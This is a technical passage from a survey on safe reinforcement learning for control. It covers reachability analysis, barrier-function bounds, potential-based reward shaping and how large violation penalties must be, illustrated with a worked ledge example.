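A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a function ℓ(x) that measures the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to an obstacle. It is positive in safe states and zero or negative in a violation. The value V is the smallest margin that will occur up to a final step K, if the controller acts to keep that margin large and a disturbance such as wind acts to make it small. In discrete time, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026),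 in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the recursion

V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V( f(x, u, d), k + 1 ) ), with V(x, K) = ℓ(x).

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The calculation works backwards from the last step, as value iteration does, but keeps the worst margin instead of averaging probabilities. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the controller cannot rule out a violation within the horizon under the worst-case disturbance.

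Two cars are each 20 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, with no disturbance. The first is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, so its worst margin, V, is 10 metres. The second is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres, so V is −20 metres if ℓ counts distance beyond the wall as negative. Both cars have the same margin now, but the faster one will hit the wall even under full braking. The result also depends on the horizon. The faster car covers 17.5 metres in the first second of full braking, so a one-second calculation gives it a margin of 2.5 metres and classifies it as safe, although it hits the wall about 0.2 seconds later.

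In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Without a disturbance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, write it as

0 = min( ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) ),

where f is now the rate of change of the state. At least one of the two terms must be zero. Either the present margin is the worst one, or the value stays constant as the system moves under the best control.

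V is a margin, not a probability. A value of 2 metres means the controller can keep at least 2 metres away against the worst disturbance in the model, but it does not show how likely that disturbance is. With a long enough horizon, the tube corresponds to the states whose minimal risk is above zero, so L would be in it however rare the slip was. The engineer also has to bound the disturbance, because unbounded noise would usually put every state in the tube.

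Ganai and colleagues consider this number a weak training signal because it changes only when the worst moment of a run changes. An agent that avoids several smaller violations but not the largest gets no credit for the improvement.

The standard solvers divide the state space into a grid and compute V in every cell. With N cells per axis and n state variables, the grid has Nⁿ cells, so memory and running time grow exponentially with n. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports the performance of a fast solver on one workstation graphics card. Its test problems with three and four variables involve one vehicle evading another.

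| State variables | Points per axis | Cells | Time for one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

Weekly and Bayen report that earlier robotics work typically spent minutes to hours on each case and then used the result as a fixed table. A robot could now recompute a small problem many times per second, for instance when the wind changes. But memory and time still grow quickly with grid resolution and the number of variables. Going from 31 to 51 points per axis in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by about 7 and the time by about 14, partly because smaller cells require smaller time steps. At 51 points per axis, six variables would need about 70 gigabytes for a single copy of V, and the 13 variables of a common quadrotor model would give some 10²² cells.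 Weekly and Bayen say that they "only move the constants" and recommend other methods above four dimensions.

Those other methods mostly replace the grid with a neural network. Feng and colleagues trained one backwards in time, a few steps at a time, and tested it on systems with up to 80 state variables. The 80-variable problem was to reach a target rather than avoid one. It splits into simple parts, so the network could be compared with an exact answer. The network wrongly accepted about 2.1% of the states it should have rejected.

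Flying a quadrotor with 13 variables through a gate was harder in practice. The network had labelled as safe 0.14% of the states from which the learned controller failed, and as unsafe about 20% of the states from which it succeeded. A separate statistical test confirmed a violation rate of at most 1% for most of the region that the network labelled safe, which is a much weaker guarantee than the equation's worst-case one.

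Lee and colleagues address the same difficulty that appeared when G kept its wrong value of 1. Without discounting, the recursion is not a contraction, so a sweep may not bring two different guesses closer together, and an error can persist. A discount factor is the usual remedy, but it changes the value being computed. Lee and colleagues instead solve one time slice after another. Each target gives weight 1 − β to the later slice, which is already solved, and weight β to the current one. Since β is below 1, errors shrink in every sweep, and the exact scheme converges to the undiscounted value as the steps in time and space get smaller. They tested the method on systems with up to 40 variables.

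An engineer who cannot remove the errors may prefer to err on the side of caution. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network towards a tube larger than the true one, so that the network is more likely to reject a safe state than to accept a dangerous one.

### Barrier functions that bound the probability from above

Barrier functions can give a probability in a continuous random environment without a grid, although it is only an upper bound. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and requires that its expected value not fall too fast:

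E[ h(s_{k+1}) | s_k ] ≥ κ · h(s_k), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 1 the expected value may not fall at all, so only bad luck can take the agent out of the safe set. How much bad luck is plausible depends on the randomness of h. Let δ be the furthest that h can fall below its expected value in one step, and let σ² be a limit on its variance in one step. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps:

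P(exit within K steps) ≤ T( κ^K · h(s₀) / δ, σ√K / δ ),

where T(λ, ξ) = ( ξ² / (λ + ξ²) )^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ.

The ledge example shows how loose the bound can be. D cannot meet the condition for κ of 0.5 or more, because its next step leads to X with probability 0.5, so D must count as unsafe. If h is 1 at G and −0.1 at D, its expected value after L is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89, so h can be 0.89 at L with κ = 1. The most h can fall is δ = 0.99, and σ is 0.33. For K = 1, which covers the slip, the formula gives 0.26, while the true probability is 0.1.

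The bound is much looser if δ is large. Kaypak and colleagues use a neural network for h whose output lies between −1 and 1, which guarantees only δ = 2. They therefore prove a version that allows h to fall by more than δ with small probability. This version adds K times the probability of such a fall to the bound. When κ is below 1, it also replaces √K with a smaller number. The table compares the two versions for h(s₀) = 1, σ = 0.05, K = 25 and normally distributed noise.

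| κ | Original bound, δ = 2 | New bound, δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The choice of κ matters about as much as the version of the bound. Kaypak and colleagues used κ = 0.95 in their experiments, which gives the agent more freedom but weakens the guarantee. For fixed δ and σ, the original bound approaches 1 as K grows, so it is useless over unlimited time.

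Checking the condition takes far less computation than filling a grid. Kaypak and colleagues test it at the average next state and subtract an allowance for the spread, so they don't have to average h over many random outcomes. Finding h is harder. Ganai and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for general nonlinear systems, and that the safe sets obtained from h tend to be too small. If h is learned, the bound applies to real violations only when every state with h ≥ 0 is truly safe. If the dynamics are learned as well, the condition also needs enough slack to cover the model's errors. The experiments used simulated robots with three or four physical state variables, and a grid solver can now handle systems of about that size in a fraction of a second.

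## Adding the risk to the reward: refunded and unrefunded penalties

Once every state has a risk ρ(s), the designer still has to turn it into a reward. A plain penalty subtracts λρ(s′) each time the agent enters a state s′, where the weight λ converts a probability into units of reward. A potential charges for the same risk but refunds the charge when the agent leaves the state. The designer sets Φ(s) = −λρ(s) and adds

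F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Without discounting, this equals λ(ρ(s) − ρ(s′)), so the agent pays when its risk rises and gets paid when its risk falls.

Extra rewards without such a balance can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Similarly, if a designer gives the agent a safety bonus for lowering its risk but no penalty for raising it, the agent can earn reward by repeatedly approaching an edge and backing away.

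### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run. For three steps they are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. Over T steps the sum is therefore

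γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the run starts at s₀. If the potential is zero where the run ends, the return of every run from s₀ changes by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), so the difference in expected return between any two policies stays the same. This also holds in a task that never ends if the potential is bounded, because discounting then shrinks γ^T Φ(s_T) to zero as T grows.

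For a single decision, the extra rewards change the action's value from Q(s, a) to Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

A correctly built potential therefore cannot make an optimal agent safer, however large λ is. It can only speed up learning of a policy that is already optimal under the original reward.

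Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people sometimes overstate. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other extra reward based on single transitions is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. A plain penalty may still leave it unchanged in a particular environment.

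### The potential must be zero where the run ends

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the guarantee fails because the run ends. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter one end state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or another with reward 100 and potential 10. With the extra rewards, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore wrongly prefers the first, which has the lower original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

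Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if a step limit cuts the run short. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Giving every end state the same non-zero potential is also harmless without discounting, because it adds the same amount to every run, but with discounting that amount would depend on the run's length.

An earlier suggestion was to omit the extra reward on the final step. This doesn't work, because the total then still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's actions.

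Even the correct rule can disrupt learning when potentials are negative, as risk potentials are. When a time limit cuts off a run in a risky state, the rule refunds the whole penalty. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) reports this effect in a grid world where each step carried a penalty of 1 and the potentials were large and negative. Some learners kept returning to a state where an earlier run had been cut off, and did not reach the goal within the training budget.

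### The ledge example with λ = 20

Suppose λ = 20, there is no discounting, and ρ is the minimal risk. The potential is 0 at S, W and G, −2 at L and −20 at D. The formula also gives −20 at X, where the violation has already happened, but the proof requires 0 there because the run ends at X. The table shows the extra reward for each step under both choices and under a plain penalty. An agent that slips spends on average one more step in D before the step on which it falls.

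| Step | Average number per ledge trip | Potential, X kept at −20 | Potential, X reset to 0 | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| L to G | 0.9 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| L to D | 0.1 | −18 | −18 | −20 |
| D to D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| D to X | 0.1 | 0 | +20 | −20 |

Multiplying each extra reward by the average number of such steps gives the expected totals:

- Potential with X kept at −20: −2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = −2.
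- Potential with X reset to 0: −2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 + 0.1 × 20 = 0.
- Plain penalty: −2 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = −8.

The road has no risky states, so it is still worth 8. The ledge was worth 9 and is now worth 7, 9 or 1. The agent switches to the road in the first and third cases. In the second, where the potential is correct, it still takes the ledge and falls once in ten trips.

When X keeps its potential of −20, the ledge loses exactly λ times its risk. The refunds cancel every penalty except the 20 still outstanding in runs that end at X, so the best policy is the same as with a single late penalty of 20 for a violation. Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted difference gives the same ranking when ξ = 1/λ.

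A designer who forgets to reset the potential at X may thus get a safer agent by accident. The effect disappears if the task discounts rewards and the agent stays at X forever instead of ending the run. Each further step at X adds (1 − γ)λ to the reward, and these additions sum to a full refund. It is clearer to write the late penalty explicitly into the reward and reset the potential.

### Why a plain penalty counts the same risk repeatedly

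The plain penalty adds up to four times λ × 0.1. The agent is penalised for the possible fall on entering L, on average twice in D, and again at X for the fall itself.

The expected risk stays the same from one step to the next, because a risk of 0.1 at L means a 0.9 chance of moving to a state with risk 0 and a 0.1 chance of moving to one with risk 1. The expected charge is therefore 2 on each of the first three steps. It then halves at each step as runs end at X, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8.

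The total therefore depends on how long the danger lasts as well as how likely the violation is. If the agent fell from D with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.5, it would spend 1,000 steps there on average, and the total for the ledge would be 2 + 2,000 + 2 = 2,004, even though the probability of a fall would still be 0.1.

This can even encourage a violation. An agent in D would choose to fall at once if it could, because every extra step there adds a penalty of 20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

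Errors in the risk estimate also matter more with a plain penalty. Suppose the estimate for L is 0.5 instead of 0.1. With X reset to 0, the potential first subtracts 10. In runs that reach G, it then adds 10 back. In runs that slip, it subtracts another 10 and adds back 20 at the fall. The total is still zero in both cases, though the error may slow learning. The plain penalty on the ledge, however, rises from 8 to 16, which can change the policy that the agent is learning.

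### When to keep the optimum and when to change it

A potential is useful when the reward already contains an adequate penalty for violations but the penalty arrives too late. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart when only a crash is penalised. A potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright helps the learner find out quickly that tipping is bad, without changing the best policy.

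On the ledge, the corresponding design has a penalty of 20 at X and a potential that is zero there. The fall from D now brings −20 from the penalty and +20 from the refund, which cancel. The extra rewards for the other steps are still −2 for choosing the ledge, −18 for slipping and +2 for reaching G. The net deductions for choosing the ledge, slipping and falling are therefore 2, 18 and 0, which are 20 times the costs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 that the method of Gelo and colleagues would give with perfect predictions.

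The minimal risk fits this design particularly well. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function as a potential. In an undiscounted task whose only reward is −λ for a violation, that function is −λρ_min. With this potential, the average immediate penalty is 0 for the safest action in any state and λ times the added risk for any other action. At S, the penalty is 0 for the road and 2 for the ledge.

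If the reward has no term for violations, the designer has to change which policy is optimal. A late penalty does this while counting the risk only once. Thomas and colleagues use an unrefunded late penalty and choose its size so that an optimal policy takes only safe actions.

A plain penalty before the violation is useful when the designer also wants a safety margin. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The controller did not observe the pillars' size or exact position. The reward fell by 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and, in one version, also by up to 1.5 per step for each pillar within 8 centimetres. This extra penalty has the form of a plain penalty, although it depends on distance rather than the probability of a collision. Hao trained every controller with pillars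 of radius 30 mm and also tested them with larger ones. A success counts as safe if the arm reaches the goal without a collision.

| Penalty during training | Smallest clearance at 30 mm | Safe successes at 30 mm | Safe successes at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision, 0.2, plus proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

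The rewards produced similar results at the training radius, so the margin helped only when the pillars were larger. A collision penalty fifty times larger did not reliably produce such a margin, since only two of ten training runs kept safe success above 50% at 55 mm. A true potential would have refunded the penalty as the arm moved away, so the best policy would have stayed close to the pillars.

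The margin lengthened the path by about 19%, and at the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of tests with the proximity penalty, against 99.0% without it. The version with the proximity penalty was also penalised for rising above the pillars, but Hao found that removing the proximity penalty alone reduced the clearance to 8.4 mm. These results come from one simulated task, and the margin was fixed because the controller had no information about the pillars' size.

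### Which penalties are potentials

Hao calls the proximity penalty an "artificial potential field", written Φ, after the fields used in robot motion planning to push a robot away from obstacles. Hao says that the penalty is not a potential in the sense of Ng and colleagues, because it depends on the state itself and not on a change between states. Other writers are less careful, and a reader who sees the word "potential" may wrongly assume that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

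We can check whether a penalty changes the optimal policy by adding up the extra rewards along a run. If the total depends only on the starting state, the optimal policy stays the same. Subtracting λρ(s′) at every step fails this test, whatever it is called. For example, the fear penalty of Lipton and colleagues is an unrefunded penalty based on a learned estimate of danger.

Small changes to the formula can matter too. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In a discounted task the terms then no longer cancel. A state entered at step t and left at the next step contributes

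γ^(t−1) · (1 − γ) · Φ(s_t)

to the return, which is a plain penalty with weight (1 − γ)λ. With γ = 0.99 this is one hundredth of λ, but it still accumulates if the agent stays in a risky state for a long time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* declines to call its own generated rewards potential-based partly because they do not enforce this discount correction.

A refund can also be added to a penalty that lacks one. Forbes and colleagues convert extra rewards into a form that preserves the optimum by subtracting, by the end of the run, all the extra reward the agent has received. On the ledge, this would return the 8 that the plain penalty deducted, and the agent would prefer the ledge again. Their proof requires that the extra reward at each step does not depend on later actions.

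### Potentials that change during training

A learned risk estimate changes as the agent gains experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the earlier proofs, which had assumed a fixed potential. Their extra reward is

γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t),

where Φ_t is the potential at step t. The same number is charged on arrival in a state and refunded on departure, so the sum still cancels.

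Suppose the estimated risk of L rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the agent is there. If the program applied a penalty of 2 on arrival, using the old estimate, and refunds 6 on departure, using the new one, the agent gains 4 only because the estimate changed. To avoid this, the program has to store the penalty it applied.

Replay makes it harder to keep the potentials consistent, because the learner stores past steps and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the potentials no longer cancel if the learner updates the next state's potential but keeps the old value for the current state. Updating both gives a valid fixed potential at that moment, but every update then changes the learner's problem slightly.

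It is less clear how far the guarantee extends when the potential depends on the learner, as an estimate of policy risk does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, arguing that if the potential depends on the agent's current policy or value estimates, the proof covers a larger process that includes those quantities, and one should not claim the same result for the original environment alone.

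### Why learning speed still depends on the potential

For learners that keep a table of Q-values, adding a fixed potential is the same as choosing different starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners with the same experiences. One receives the extra rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a), while the other receives only the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

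Suppose their tables still differ by Φ(s) when they update on a step from s to s′. Without the extra reward, the second learner's error is

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) + γΦ(s′) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q is the first learner's table. This is also the first learner's error once F is included, so both tables change by the same amount and the difference stays at Φ(s). It is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave alike under any rule that looks only at differences between actions, such as usually taking the best one and occasionally a random one.

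In the ledge example, this means starting with estimates of −2 for L and −20 for D. The estimate for choosing the ledge at S then starts to fall after the first step onto it, whereas with a late penalty alone it took about twenty trips and two falls to start falling. If the reward also contains the late penalty, the early warning matches what the agent will eventually learn. Otherwise, the warning fades as the estimate for the ledge rises towards 9.

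Wiewiora notes, however, that a learner whose initial values are below the optimal ones may need exponentially many steps to find a goal, whereas high initial values keep the number polynomial in deterministic environments. A risk potential lowers the values of dangerous states, so the agent is likely to visit them less during training. This may prevent accidents, but it may also delay finding a goal that lies beyond those states.

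*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as unrealistically strict. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, and Forbes and colleagues report that Devlin and Kudenko proved it fails for potentials that change during training.

Müller and Kudenko show how much starting values matter even when the potential is ideal, in this case the optimal value function. On a 25-by-25 grid, learners that started with all values at 0 or 0.01 soon found the goal efficiently, but those that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. On the first visit to a state, an action's estimate rises only if its reward, including F, exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. Starting values that are poorly matched to the potential can therefore make good actions look bad, or bad ones look good.

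Adding a constant to the potential of every state where the run does not end corrects the mismatch. This leaves the best policy unchanged but shifts the reward on every ordinary step. A designer adds the constant λ, perhaps without noticing, by using λ times the probability of staying safe, λ(1 − ρ), as the potential instead of −λρ. With λ = 20 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 0.2.

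The shift also mattered for neural networks. Müller and Kudenko tried several shifts in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1. Only shifts of 0 and +1 per step led to reliable solutions, and +1, which cancels the step reward, gave the best policies. On the pole-balancing task, shifts of zero or below beat learning without a potential, while positive shifts left performance close to zero.

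Changing λ cannot replace this correction, because λ also sets the refund at the end of the run. If X has potential zero and the reward contains no penalty for a violation, the first fall from D gives a reward of +20, as if it were a success. A late penalty at least as large as λ prevents this.

With discounting, a negative potential can also reward a step that increases the risk. The extra reward λ(ρ(s) − γρ(s′)) is positive whenever the new risk is less than 1/γ times the old one. With λ = 20 and γ = 0.9, a step that raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.55 earns +0.1. The extra rewards still balance out over the whole run, but an agent that acts on its early value estimates may move towards danger. Müller and Kudenko conclude that no continuous potential can give every small change the right sign.

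## How large the penalty must be

A penalty for violating the constraint makes an agent avoid violations only if it outweighs whatever the agent can gain by risking one. In a deterministic environment, a large enough penalty exists under mild assumptions. When outcomes are random, the required penalty depends on the smallest risk the agent should refuse, and it grows without limit as that risk approaches zero.

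### Why a finite penalty is enough when nothing is random

Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty p once, at the moment of failure. They prove that, for every p above some finite threshold p*, the best controller under the penalised reward is also the best of the controllers that never fail. They call the resulting value function a safe value function.

The proof compares states inside and outside the viability kernel. Inside it, a safe controller never pays the penalty, so the best value it can achieve does not depend on p. Outside it, failure is certain. If failure comes within T_f steps and the largest reward on the way is R ≥ 0, the value of a doomed state is at most

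R · (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) − p · γ^(T_f).

Only the second term depends on p, and it lowers the value without limit as p grows. Above p*, even the most rewarded step out of the kernel has a lower value than the least rewarded step that stays inside. The agent therefore never leaves, and increasing the penalty further only lowers the values of states the agent does not visit.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, a common limit T_f on the time to failure, and exact values. A neural network may not keep the values inside and outside the kernel independent, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

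The threshold depends on discounting and on how long the fall lasts, as their example of a robot on a shelf shows. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it drives on the shelf, gains 1 per unit while it falls, and gets nothing once it has parked at the far end, five time units from the edge. Without discounting, a robot at the edge would lose 5 by driving to safety and gain 1 from a fall that lasts one unit, so the penalty would have to exceed 6. If a reward t units away is multiplied by e^(−t), the threshold is 4.4. For a fall lasting five units it is about 295, because the penalty then comes so late that discounting removes most of it.

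The required penalty depends just as much on the task reward. In a second example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is 1 at the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. A reward of 1 for being near the right distance, at any speed, raises the required penalty to 111, because the satellite can collect that reward before it fails. A negative reward for high speed and thruster use raises it to 136, because some safe states then have lower values than states from which failure is unavoidable.

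The guarantee is weaker for algorithms that also reward randomness in the policy, such as the widely used soft actor-critic. Their best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value and α is a setting called the temperature. If α = 1 and the safe action has a value 5 higher than the unsafe one, the agent still takes the unsafe one with probability 0.007. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly when randomness is rewarded. But above a finite threshold, the penalised and constrained solutions have the same most likely action in each state, so an engineer can train with the randomness and then always use the most likely action.

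### How the delay drives up the penalty

Thomas and colleagues give a simpler bound. In their version, an agent that violates the constraint stays in that state and pays C at every step forever. They assume that a violation follows within H* steps of an unsafe action, so the most an agent can earn after one is r_max for H* steps, followed by −C:

( r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − C · γ^H* ) / (1 − γ).

The least it can earn by staying safe is r_min at every step, or r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the first amount is below the second, which rearranges to

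C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column converts C into a single penalty applied at the violation, C / (1 − γ), which is the form Massiani and colleagues use.

| H* | γ | C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.649 | 649 |

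Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1 if H* counts the steps from a doomed state to the violation, as in the paper's definition, because the action that leads into the doomed state adds one step. This raises the first figure for C from 0.106 to 0.117.

The bound is conservative because it assumes that a doomed agent earns the maximum reward until the violation and a safe one earns the minimum forever. But the required penalty does grow exponentially with the delay, as the falling robot showed. A higher discount factor reduces the penalty considerably, though it can also change which safe policy is best. The other remedy is to shorten the delay. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. If a designer could recognise every doomed state and apply the penalty on entry, a C of just over 0.01 would be enough at γ = 0.99,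 however long the violation took to follow.

### What changes when the violation is only a chance

On the ledge, with a single penalty P for a fall and no discounting, the road is worth 8 and the ledge 9 − 0.1P. The agent prefers the road only if P exceeds 10. If the probability of slipping is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the ledge is worth 9.99 − 0.001P, and P must exceed 1,990. For a slip probability ε the threshold is

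P > 2/ε − 10.

If the agent slips once in a billion trips, the penalty must exceed about two billion to deter it. No single finite penalty can therefore deter the agent from every non-zero risk. The agent refuses a risk only when the penalty exceeds the extra expected reward divided by the extra probability of a violation. With P = 1,000, it takes the ledge whenever the slip probability is below about 0.2%. That may be sensible, but the designer should know that the penalty allows it.

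Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments that runs into this difficulty. They look for a penalty C that makes the agent prefer every action with minimal risk below p to every action with minimal risk of p or more, assuming that the riskier actions cause a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their calculation ends by dividing by qγ^H − p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so this divisor is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty satisfies the original inequality. The calculation could work only if the risks on either side of the threshold were far apart, as they are in a deterministic environment.

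Making the penalty infinite doesn't solve the problem either. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a limit on worst-case cost, proves that letting the penalty grow without bound gives almost certain safety if some policy meets the constraint. If none does, every policy scores minus infinity. For example, if the road also had a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, it would score the same as the ledge.

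A designer may also want to permit some risk, and a penalty is a poor tool for that. If the probability of a fall is limited to 0.05, the best policy on the original ledge is the coin toss, but no value of P reliably produces it. The agent always takes the ledge when P is below 10 and always takes the road when P is above 10. At exactly 10 both are worth 8, so the agent is indifferent between all mixtures of the two, including always taking the ledge. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a non-zero risk.

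Still, a sufficient penalty exists for any given finite environment. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) prove this in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* for agents that try to reach a goal at low cost and receive a penalty D on entering a dead end, defined as any state from which the goal cannot be reached. Above some threshold for D, the best policies are exactly those that first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise the cost of the successful runs. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them, and D only has to be large enough for that difference to outweigh any saving in cost.

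Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but found a suitable value easy to guess. On all 21 benchmark planning problems, D = 500 gave a policy that was also optimal under the stricter ranking, and computing that policy was at least ten times faster than applying the ranking directly.

### ROSARL: a penalty from controllability and diameter

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to replace the guess with a formula. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every run ends either in a safe goal state or in an unsafe one, and they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible from every state. Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

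- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies.
- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For two policies, take the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of different policies.

With rewards between R_MIN and R_MAX, the "Minmax penalty" is the reward

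min( R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D / C ).

An unsafe policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D in ordinary reward, but it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C from some state. A penalty larger than (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D / C therefore always outweighs the gain.

On the ledge, the rewards lie between 0 and 10, C is 0.1, and D is 2.2 steps. The formula gives −220, although any reward below −10 is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that every reward above their bound makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. The ledge is a counterexample, since a reward of −20 makes the agent take the road. The bound makes more sense for a designer who knows only the range of the rewards. If every step on the ledge route earned 10 and every step on the road earned 0, the agent would take the road only if the reward were below −210, which is close to the formula's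 −220.

The definition of C would also fail if S had a second safe road. Two policies would then be equally safe from every state, so C would be 0 and the penalty would be infinite. A usable definition must compare only policies whose risks differ.

C and D are hard to measure from experience, so the learning algorithm instead records the highest and lowest values among the rewards it has received and the agent's own value estimates. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest recorded value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen, whichever is smaller. It omits the division by C on the grounds that C is 1 in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, each accident lowers the value estimates, which increases the next penalty.

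This correction can be slow. The first fall from the ledge brings a penalty of at most 10, and each later fall adds at most 10 more. With a slip probability of 0.001, the agent would have to fall at least 200 times, over about 200,000 ledge trips, before the penalty passed 1,990.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the learned penalty in a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies, while the learned penalty balanced speed and safety well. It also grew as the environment became more random. They then added their rule for learning the penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, in a harder version of a Safety Gym task where any collision ended the run with a reward of −1. TRPO with the rule failed far less often than plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange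 multiplier, or CPO, but it also earned less reward. The comparison supports using a larger penalty than −1, but it does not show that learning the penalty is better than choosing a large one by hand.

### What goes wrong with very large penalties

A designer who does not know the threshold could choose an enormous penalty to be sure of exceeding it, but rare and enormous penalties are hard to learn from. On the original ledge, with the penalty at its threshold of 10, the return of a ledge trip has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. With a slip probability of 0.001 and the penalty at its threshold of 1,990, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 63, so the agent needs about 110 times as many trips to estimate the mean equally well. Until the first fall, the agent estimates the return at 10, and just after it the estimate may be far too low.

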